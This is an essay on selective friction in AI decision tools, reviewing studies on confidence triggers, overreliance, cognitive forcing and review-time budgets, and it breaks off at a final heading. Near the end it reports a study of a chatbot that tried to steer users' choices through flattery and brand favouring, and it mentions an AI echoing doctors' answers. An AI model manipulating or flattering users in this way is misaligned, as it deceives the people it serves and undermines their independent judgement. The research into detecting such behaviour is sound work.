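# Selective friction in AI tools: asking for careful review only where it pays

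## What selective friction is and when it should pay

Selective friction means designing AI tools to slow people down on some cases but not on others. An accounting assistant might let its user approve forty invoices with one click each, then require the user to work out the tax on the forty-first before it shows its own figure. Designers turn to selective friction because people who work with AI accept many of its wrong answers, but making them think hard about every answer uses up the time the AI was meant to save.

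Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, define friction as a design element that deliberately adds time, effort or mental load before a person can access an AI's output, so that they consider the task consciously. It can be as simple as a second click or as demanding as a written justification. The person can still get the output, unlike with abstention, where the tool withholds the AI's answer on selected cases. A tool uses blanket friction when it applies the same friction to every case.

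Cognitive forcing is the more demanding kind of friction. It requires the person to reason before accepting the AI's advice, for example by answering first, waiting, or saying why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the practice to the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" of medicine and aviation, and notes that stricter forcing usually improves decisions but makes the tool less pleasant to use.

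Friction is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of the subject and found that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Overreliance is simpler to measure because only the cases where the AI errs count. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time is 95% accurate but has an overreliance rate of 100%. The corresponding measure of success is the catch rate, the share of AI errors that the person notices and corrects.

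### Three triggers and their blind spots

A selective tool needs a trigger, a rule for choosing which cases get the friction. The usual candidates are low AI confidence, high stakes, and inputs unlike the AI's training data.

The confidence trigger is the most direct because it relies on an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simple version in which the decision-maker always sees the AI's prediction, with a yellow flag beside it when the model's uncertainty falls within a set range. The proposal assumes good calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

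*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models from six labs had to state how sure they were of their answers. On questions where the evidence was buried, they gave 167 wrong answers. They stated a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of these (72%), and less than 50 for only 15 (9%). A tool that flagged only answers below 50 would have missed 152 of the 167. Wrong answers given with high confidence are called confident errors, and a trigger based on low confidence cannot catch them.

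Calibration is improving in some models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading July models were nearly calibrated. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

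Calibration alone would not be enough. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score which always reports the average error rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it is the same for every case. A trigger also needs what the paper calls sharpness, meaning scores that are often close to 0 or 1. In the portrait test, even the July model with the largest difference in confidence was on average only 12.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

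A model can also be badly overconfident while its confidence scores still help to rank its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but its actual success rate was 10.3%. Even so, it tended to give higher odds to the conjectures it resolved, so a designer could still use the scores by flagging the lowest tenth for review, however high those scores were. This approach fails when a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. That was true of three of the six models that judged a writer's age from text in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), so sending their low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have selected the answers more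 likely to be correct.

A stakes trigger avoids this dependence on the AI's self-assessment. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes mandatory friction in high-stakes work such as healthcare and the courts, and none in low-stakes look-ups or where a delay could be fatal. Because such a trigger ignores confidence, it can prompt review of errors the AI is confident about. But stakes measure only how bad an error would be, not whether there is one. Nearly everything in a hospital is high-stakes, so the trigger would amount to blanket friction there. It also misses small errors, which may add up, and errors in cases that turn out to be important only later.

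The unusual-input trigger is meant to catch what researchers call out-of-distribution cases, inputs that come from a different population than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors instead measure something else, some whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training examples, and others whether the prediction is unconfident. Both kinds can miss a new type of object whose features resemble those of a familiar one, and can flag an odd-looking example of a familiar type. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the mistakes an AI makes on familiar material.

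### Why people skip the check

Triggers are an attempt to put human effort where it pays. People already try to do this for themselves, and the leading account of how they do it comes from neuroscience. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, start from the idea of cognitive control, the mental work of pursuing a goal against distraction or habit. Their stock example is naming the ink colour of the word GREEN when the ink is red: reading the word is automatic, while naming the colour takes effort. They propose that the brain puts a value on each way of applying effort:

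> EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

EVC is the expected value of control. The signal is the effort being considered, defined by its task and intensity. The state is the current situation, including how hard the task is. The sum adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that much effort. The brain subtracts the cost of the effort, which rises with intensity, and picks the signal with the highest EVC. Effort should therefore increase when a right answer is worth more, and stop increasing when the added cost would exceed the added value.

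The 2013 paper proposed a theory about one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, but its central claim about behaviour has held up in a direct test. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that people put in more mental effort when good performance brings a larger reward and when their effort has more influence on whether they get it.

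Applying the formula to AI advice makes skipping the check look less like laziness. If the AI is right 19 times in 20, careful checking can prevent at most one error in every 20 cases, but it takes effort in all 20.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot runs. In some conditions the AI also showed its route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The researchers varied how much effort checking took and how much people gained by doing it.

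The researchers first varied the size of the maze. When people saw only a suggested answer, they accepted more wrong answers on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 ones. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50), where it saved the most work, but made no difference on the smallest, which people could solve at a glance. The researchers then replaced the highlighted line with written directions such as "left, up, right." Overreliance was higher with the directions, which contained the same information but took more effort to use. In a small exploratory study, the researchers colored the part of the route beyond the wall blue, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

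In the fourth study, 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other, and they overrelied less in the 50-cent half. Finally, 76 people chose between higher pay with only a suggestion and lower pay with an explanation. They gave up more money for the explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

Nine of the eleven hypotheses held. The researchers had expected the highlighted route to reduce overreliance on the medium mazes, but it did not. On the hard mazes, how much a person generally likes hard thinking made no clear difference to the route's effect. The results are good support for the cost-benefit account, but they come from favourable conditions. The stakes were low, and the explanations exposed every error, which explanations from real AI systems do not do. The direction of these effects is therefore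 safer to generalize than their size.

On this account, friction changes how people weigh going along with the AI against checking its output. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing makes going along take more effort. A flag instead raises the benefit that a person expects from checking.

There is an obvious objection. If people already weigh costs against benefits, why should a tool overrule them? One answer is that the person who does the checking often does not pay for the error. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational, fully informed person accepts AI advice:

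> P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If the effort of solving a case is worth 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the person will go along with an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. This is sensible for them, but it may be bad for an employer or a patient who has far more at stake.

The other answer is that people misjudge the stakes and the AI's reliability when they decide how much to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 AI users, who matched their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, much as the theory predicts. But they relied on their own perceptions of the stakes and the AI's reliability. The researchers then had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the automatic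 checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Holstein and colleagues used bonuses to encourage people to do their own work, and compared targeted with untargeted bonuses. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images, with AI suggestions. One group earned a flat reward per correct answer, a second earned a bonus for any image they solved themselves, and a third could earn that bonus only where the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The bonus on every image also encouraged people to game the system by choosing to "solve" an image and then submitting the AI's answer, which they did at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% with no bonus.

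The ordering favors selective friction, but one-point differences between groups of 60 people are too small to rely on. The third group, which had the targeted bonus, was also slower, finishing 23.6 images on average against 25.4 with no bonus. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with no bonus. Whether the targeted bonus was worthwhile depends on how much the extra time per image matters.

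### The designer's rule

A designer can do the same sum for a single case. Friction on it pays when

> (chance the AI is wrong) × (gain in catch rate) × (cost of an error) > (cost of the check) + (expected harm from overturning right answers)

The second term is the easiest to overlook. Errors that people would have caught anyway don't count as a benefit of friction, and if a reviewer can't see the mistake even after careful study, the left side is zero however doubtful the case. The last term is included because reconsidering also leads people to change right answers to wrong ones, and they have many more chances to do so when the AI is usually right.

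The terms on the left multiply, so whether friction is worthwhile depends on both the stakes and the chance of an error. Suppose friction raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points. If an error would waste 600 minutes but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, it justifies 0.24 minutes of checking. An error that would waste 60 minutes and has a 1 in 5 chance of being present justifies 4.8 minutes.

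Kiyani and colleagues study automated pipelines that can accept an answer, reject it, or send it for an expensive check such as human inspection. They prove that, with a calibrated score, an optimal policy needs only two cut-offs. It accepts answers that score above the higher one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest for the check.

An invented example applies the rule to a whole workload. An AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Users catch 30% of the errors without friction and 70% with it. A forced check takes 1 minute, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes. For simplicity, the example assumes that users never overturn a right answer. The selective tool flags 100 cases, which include 20 of the 50 errors.

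| Arrangement | Errors missed | Minutes lost to errors | Minutes of forced checks | Net gain over no friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 35 | 2,100 | 0 | – |
| Blanket friction | 15 | 900 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Selective, unflagged catch rate stays at 30% | 27 | 1,620 | 100 | 380 |
| Selective, unflagged catch rate falls to 20% | 30 | 1,800 | 100 | 200 |
| Selective, unflagged catch rate falls to about 9% | about 33 | about 2,000 | 100 | about 0 |

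Selective friction gives the best result in the third row even though it misses almost twice as many errors as blanket friction. A one-minute check saves more time than it takes here only if the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 24, or 4.2%. Flagged cases are wrong 20% of the time, well above that threshold. Unflagged cases are wrong 3.3% of the time, so checking them takes more time than it saves on average. Blanket friction forces checks on all 900 unflagged cases, for a net loss of 180 minutes.

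The trigger in the example is mediocre, since it finds fewer than half the errors. Placing the 100 flags at random would catch only 5 errors, for a net gain of 20 minutes. To beat blanket friction, a trigger must catch at least 13 of the 50 errors with its 100 flags.

Selective friction's advantage also depends on the stakes being moderate. Once a missed error wastes more than 75 minutes, reviewing even the unflagged cases saves more than a minute per case on average, so blanket friction does better. The assumption that review never overturns a right answer makes blanket friction look better than it is. Blanket friction reviews 950 right answers, and wrongly overturning just four of them, at 60 minutes each, would wipe out its gain. Selective friction reviews only 80 right answers and could absorb six such mistakes without losing its gain.

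### What people can infer from a missing flag

The last two rows of the table cover spillover, which occurs when friction on some cases changes behaviour on cases that received none. In the fourth row, the catch rate on unflagged cases drops by ten points and the tool loses its entire lead over blanket friction. In the fifth, the tool does no better than one with no friction, although the flags work exactly as before.

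The expected value of control, the theory that recommends selective friction, also gives reason to expect some drop in checking where no flag appears. A flag on one case implies that the others are safer, which is true if the trigger is better than chance. In the example, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 3.3%. Under the theory, checking becomes less worthwhile as the chance of finding something falls.

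Some reduction is therefore reasonable, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to work out how much. In his model a worker checks an AI draft for V minutes. If the draft contains an error, the chance of having found it by then is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Write q for the chance that the draft is wrong, c for the cost of a missed error and R for the cost of repairing one that the worker finds. The best checking time is then

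> V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), with q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

and below the threshold q† it is best not to check at all. Lijo's illustration takes κ as 5 minutes, c as 600 and R as 10, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%.

With those figures and the error rates in the invented example, the worker should spend 8.9 minutes on each draft when there are no flags and the error rate is 5%. With flags, the best time rises to 15.8 minutes on flagged drafts and falls to 6.8 on the others. The catch rate on unflagged drafts falls from 83% to 75%, but this does no harm, because the share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in both groups, the same as before. A falling catch rate on unflagged cases is therefore poor evidence of harm unless one also knows how far the risk of error in those cases has fallen.

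Flagging starts to do harm when people assume that unflagged drafts must be correct. On the same figures, a worker who stops checking unflagged drafts saves about 7 minutes on each but loses nearly 15 to the extra errors. In Lijo's model, such over-trust never slows work down, so a manager who measures only speed may mistake it for an improvement.

People could go from less checking to none abruptly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), an economic model of effort under AI assistance, includes a case in which people make full effort until the AI's reliability crosses a threshold, then cut their effort all at once. Lijo saw something similar in an experiment, though his reviewer was an AI model and people may behave differently. The reviewer checked either nearly everything or very little, depending on the error rate he gave it. When he understated that rate tenfold, it checked seven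 fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

The table includes the time lost to errors people miss when they check less, but not the time they save, so it makes checking less look slightly worse than it is. The drop from 30% to 20% adds 180 minutes over 900 unflagged cases, or 12 seconds a case, so it is worthwhile if looking less closely saves more than that each time. For the drop to 9%, the figure is about 25 seconds.

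To strike that balance, people need to know how often unflagged cases are wrong, which means checking a sample of them. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose sends even a confidently accepted answer to the resource-intensive check with a small probability, and uses the results to adjust its cut-offs. Establishing a low error rate takes a large sample. By Lijo's calculation, claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong requires auditing 352 drafts in a row without an error.

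## Forcing thought on every case: the meal-planning experiment

A selective tool has to do better than blanket friction. The best starting point for judging blanket friction is a meal-planning experiment about carbohydrates, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) built cognitive forcing into an AI adviser and applied it to every question. They suspected that people rarely weigh each piece of AI advice separately, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of how good it is. If so, an explanation that nobody reads closely may only make the AI look competent.

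### The task and the designs

Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next highest amount, which was already low in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice that one was missing.

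The experiment tested three forcing designs. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and another condition offered no AI.

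The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of 199. They dropped 49 people who kept removing ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only designs outside the comparison. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve.

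| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled the catch rate, from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions, so forcing undid less than half the damage from the wrong advice. Many people who resisted the advice still failed to find the right ingredient. In both groups, about a quarter removed a different wrong ingredient.

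The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a half-minute wait to a single click, although three wrong suggestions per block may be too few to detect a difference.

### Why there was no overall gain

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve performance over all the questions as well as on those the AI got wrong, but it did not improve overall performance. The scores for forcing and for plain explanations were within two points of each other, and neither group matched the AI's 75%.

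The averages in the table give a rough idea of why. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points there should have raised the overall score for finding the ingredient by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. If the averages combine in this simple way, forcing must have lowered performance on the other three-quarters of the questions, where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%.

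The designer's rule subtracts this harm, which comes from overturning right answers. On these figures, forcing thought helps only when the AI is more than about 21% likely to be wrong. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, so forcing thought on every question gained almost nothing. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, with the same gains and losses, doing so would lower the overall score by nearly 4 points.

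A trigger that selected only the incorrect suggestions, a quarter of the total, would have raised the overall score to about 61%, compared with 57% for blanket forcing. It would also have saved time, because a 30-second wait adds six minutes if it applies to all twelve questions but only a minute and a half if it applies to three.

With a trigger that good, however, withholding the AI's advice would work better than forcing thought. People did better on the questions it flagged when they had no advice at all, so withholding it there would have raised the score to about 66%. On the same rough figures, forcing thought is the best of the three options when the chance of an error is between about 21% and 55%. Below that range it is better to show the advice as usual, and above it to withhold it.

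All these estimates are uncertain because Buçinca and colleagues give no separate results for the questions the AI got right, and the averages have margins of error of several points. The true loss on those questions could be zero or twice the estimate. The lack of a significant difference overall also doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally good.

The larger gap in the argument for selectivity is that the experiment didn't test selective forcing. The estimates assume that people would react to occasional forced questions exactly as they did to constant ones. They might react better, since a rare interruption hints at a problem with that particular suggestion. They might also check less when they aren't interrupted (spillover). A real trigger would also have to find the errors without knowing the answers.

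### A flag without forcing

One of the two comparison designs added the line "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" only when the AI was unsure. This selective element was a confidence flag of the kind described in the previous section, and it did not require users to click, wait or give their own answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and the one that never showed confidence. They do not report its results separately, so the 64% average overreliance in the table includes people who saw the flag.

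That result is discouraging for flags but hard to interpret. The researchers do not say how often the confidence line appeared beside a wrong suggestion. The trigger may have failed to show it when it was needed, or people may have seen the warning and followed the advice anyway, which would mean that a flag must be combined with something that forces people to think. They also do not report flagged and unflagged questions separately, so we cannot tell whether people were less careful when the line was absent.

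### What people thought of it

On average, people liked the forcing designs only slightly less than plain explanations, although stricter designs are expected to put users off. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with plain explanations, and their trust in its suggestions at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but not more difficult. They liked having no AI least, at 3.13.

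The stronger evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. The more people trusted or liked their version of the tool, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a sign that people least like the designs that work best. It could also mean that distrustful people check more, whichever design they use.

The averages hide a large difference by need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much a person enjoys demanding thought. The researchers measured it with four questions and divided the participants at the median. The half who scored higher got both choices right 44% of the time, against 23% for the other half.

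The half of participants who liked thinking more also seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of getting both choices right from 2% to 11%. In the other half, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing might widen the gap between people who like to think and people who don't.

The evidence for that warning is weak. The two halves benefited almost equally on the simpler measure, finding the right ingredient to remove. The catch rate rose from 8% to 29% in one half and from 9% to 26% in the other. The researchers also tested each half separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

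The half of participants who enjoyed thinking more rated the forcing designs lower than plain explanations, both for liking (3.44 against 3.75) and for trust (3.56 against 3.89). In the other half, neither rating differed significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept stricter forcing and gain more from it. A designer who asked users who enjoy thinking what they wanted would probably give them less friction than is good for their accuracy.

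### The proposal for selective forcing

People may refuse to use a tool that constantly gets in their way, so Buçinca and colleagues suggested using the most effective forms of forcing only in "a small fraction of cases" where they should substantially improve the final decision.

Their proposed trigger comes close to the designer's rule and is more ambitious than a confidence threshold. It would predict how well a person and an AI would do together on a particular question, with and without forcing, and apply forcing where the difference was large. The inputs to that prediction would include the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

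Such a trigger is hard to build because it needs data on how people behave under each design, as well as on how often the AI is right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is a later attempt to learn a policy of this kind.

### Blanket forcing since 2021

Later experiments have not shown that forcing thought on every case reliably reduces overreliance. It has worked best on tasks where people can see the error if they look carefully. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of forcing in which people got incomplete explanations and had to work out the rest. In its experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a complete solution reduced it more.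 That fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort.

Forcing had no detectable effect on a harder kind of judgement. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made AI-assisted decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: none of the designs reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, and they failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. This is probably because extra thought can help people spot a missing ingredient in a photograph but may not help them predict whether a patient will become violent.

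Having people answer before they see the AI's advice, perhaps the most natural form of forcing, has also had disappointing results in medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases based on real patients, along with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%, while those who wrote down their own assessment before consulting it scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored before they saw the AI's advice. But those who used the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

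The trial did not directly test overreliance, and it was a hard setting for forcing because the AI alone scored well above the unaided doctors. When the AI is usually the better judge, a person who commits to an answer first has more to lose by sticking to it. Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw that the meal experiment could not have had. The doctors pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on them. An AI that echoes the user's answer is a poor check on it, so a tool that asks people to answer first should hide that answer from the model until it has produced its own.

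The wording of the prompt matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI output for five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan listing the AI's proposed steps and a draft based on that plan. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

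The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, significantly fewer than the group that considered what might go wrong, which accepted the most. But no forcing group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, even though people rated the combination as the most helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise is the most effective. A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for personal traits and for the task, appears to contradict this. It puts that group's accuracy at 33%, the lowest of the four, against 52% for people with no forcing. The ranking of the groups is the exact reverse of the one in the raw data. The pattern across tasks is also reversed, with faulty drafts appearing easier to judge than sound ones. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis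 had counted wrong judgements as right ones, in which case it would support the assumptions exercise. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the raw comparison is the safer guide, and it shows no clear benefit of the exercise over a plain button.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment combined forcing with a trigger. Their software monitored conversations between 150 participants and a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. When the software detected manipulation, some participants saw a warning, and others saw a warning and had to write a response to it. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations with no protection, 53.7% with the warning alone, and 63.0% when they also had to respond. Only the warning alone was significantly better than no protection, and the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly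 from each other. With about 30 people in each group, this does not show that requiring a response weakens a well-timed warning, but there was no sign that it strengthened one.

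## More time for cases where the AI is unsure: the student-grades experiment

Software that screens a multinational's invoices for fraud may process tens of thousands a day, and even if it flags only a small share, the experts who check them can be overwhelmed. Spending more time on one invoice leaves less for the others. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore treated total review time as fixed and worked out how to divide it. They proposed that people spend more time on cases where the AI is unsure and less on cases where it is confident.

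The experiment started from the idea of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people stop once they reach something plausible. On one account, it is sensible to give up some accuracy to save time in this way, much as the expected value of control would predict. If so, people with more time should be more willing to move away from the AI's answer when it is wrong.

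### Ten seconds or twenty-five

In the first experiment, 47 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with the prediction of an AI, which was a simple statistical model. They first did 15 practice cases, in which they learned the right answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. They had chosen practice cases that matched this figure, but the AI was right on only 66.5% of the held-out test data.

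The 36 test cases came in four blocks of nine. Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, with a different time for each block in random order, and could not move on until the time was up. In each block, the researchers reversed two correct predictions to make them wrong. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

Each of those percentages is based on only 94 judgements. The fitted trend was a gain of one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

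Planted errors are also unusually easy to find, because the model had reached the right answer from the same ten facts before the researchers reversed it, and a careful reader could do the same. The AI was right on 21 of the 36 cases as shown, so besides the eight planted errors there were seven that the model had made itself. On the 28 unaltered cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, and extra time made no visible difference. They therefore caught at most about 40% of the model's own errors, even if every disagreement fell on one. The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, suspects that the 10% figure is a charting mistake because it is so low, but nobody outside the team can check because the data aren't public.

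People who take longer do not always rely less on the AI. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) and other recent work examine which cases deserve a person's time at all, but *Raising the Stakes* (2025) casts doubt on whether extra time helps. In that study, people facing higher stakes deliberated longer and tended to accept more wrong advice. However, they chose their own pace and may have taken longer because they were confused, so this finding does not contradict an experiment that set the time for participants.

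### Dividing the budget

A person who sees an AI's prediction ends up right either by agreeing with a right one or by disagreeing with a wrong one. With only two possible answers,

> P(final answer right) = P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + P(disagree | AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

If extra time makes people disagree more, it raises the second part of the sum and may lower the first. It is therefore worth most where the AI is likely to be wrong. A tool cannot know that for certain, so Rastogi and colleagues sort cases by the AI's confidence. Write A_low(t) for the share of final answers that are right on low-confidence cases when people get t seconds each, and A_high(t) for the same share on high-confidence cases. Their result needs one assumption:

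> if t₁ < t₂, then A_low(t₁) ≤ A_low(t₂) and A_high(t₁) ≥ A_high(t₂)

In words, extra time never hurts on the low-confidence cases and never helps on the others. The best policy is then to give every high-confidence case the minimum time, t_min, and every low-confidence case the maximum the budget allows, t_max, where

> (share of low-confidence cases × t_max) + (share of high-confidence cases × t_min) = average time per case

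Moving a second from a confident case to an unsure one cannot lower accuracy on either, so time should be shifted until the confident cases reach the minimum. For example, if the AI is unsure about half the cases, and the time per case averages 17.5 seconds with a minimum of 10, each unsure case gets 25 seconds.

Rastogi and colleagues justify giving people more time when the AI is unsure by assuming that a person with no time accepts the AI's answer, and that more time moves their accuracy towards what they would achieve alone. If so, extra time helps where people are more accurate than the AI and does harm where they are less accurate. The AI's low confidence is only an indirect sign that people would do better, and a poor one if people also do badly on those cases.

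Later work makes the same point about choosing cases for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking cases by much the same factors as the designer's rule, including whether a reviewer could do anything about an error. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* compared ways of choosing which cases to send to a human reader, with review budgets from 5% to 50% of cases. Under one set of rewards, choosing the cases where the reader's input was likely to improve the decision worked better at every budget than a ranking that ignored the reader. Under another set, included as a control, it had no consistent advantage.

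Taken literally, the theorem implies that the minimum time should be zero, so that people accept confident predictions without reading them. Rastogi and colleagues keep some time for these predictions because the AI's stated confidence only approximates its chance of being right, and human oversight gives some protection when calibration is poor. The theorem does not help in judging how much time to keep.

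### The policy in practice

The second experiment had 479 participants and used the same task with a weaker AI. The researchers withheld three informative facts from the model, including weekly study hours, so that people would have information it lacked. They set the cut-off for high confidence at 75%, which split the 40 test cases in half. One group worked without AI. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per case, but the time was divided differently across the cases.

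| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Confidence-based time | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Confidence-based time with label | same, plus the AI's confidence ("low" or "high") | 61.9% | 43.8% |

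Because the total time was the same, the experiment fairly compares spending more time on cases where the AI was unsure with spreading time evenly. Targeting time alone did not improve results. The group that also saw the label did significantly better than the other AI groups on cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, but not over all cases.

One reason is that the AI's confidence was a weak guide to where it was wrong. The AI was right on 60% of all cases and 70% of the confident ones, so it must have been right on about 50% of the unsure ones. That puts 10 of its 16 errors among the 20 cases that got extra time, compared with the eight expected if those cases had been chosen at random.

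People were also poor at resisting wrong predictions even when they had plenty of time. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds got 61.8% of cases right without seeing its prediction and 37.5% after seeing it. The label recovered less than a third of the accuracy that the constant-time group had lost.

Lower accuracy on the other cases offset most of the label's benefit. A gain of 7.4 points over constant time on a quarter of the cases should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 2 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.4. As in the meal experiment, the most likely explanation is that people who reject more wrong advice also reject more right advice, although differences this small could be due to chance.

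The knowledge that people had and the AI lacked went largely unused. Using the AI's answers where it was confident and people's unaided answers on the rest would have scored about 68%, assuming that, on cases the AI got right, people working alone were equally accurate in both halves. They probably found the confident cases easier, which would make the figure lower.

### The label or the time

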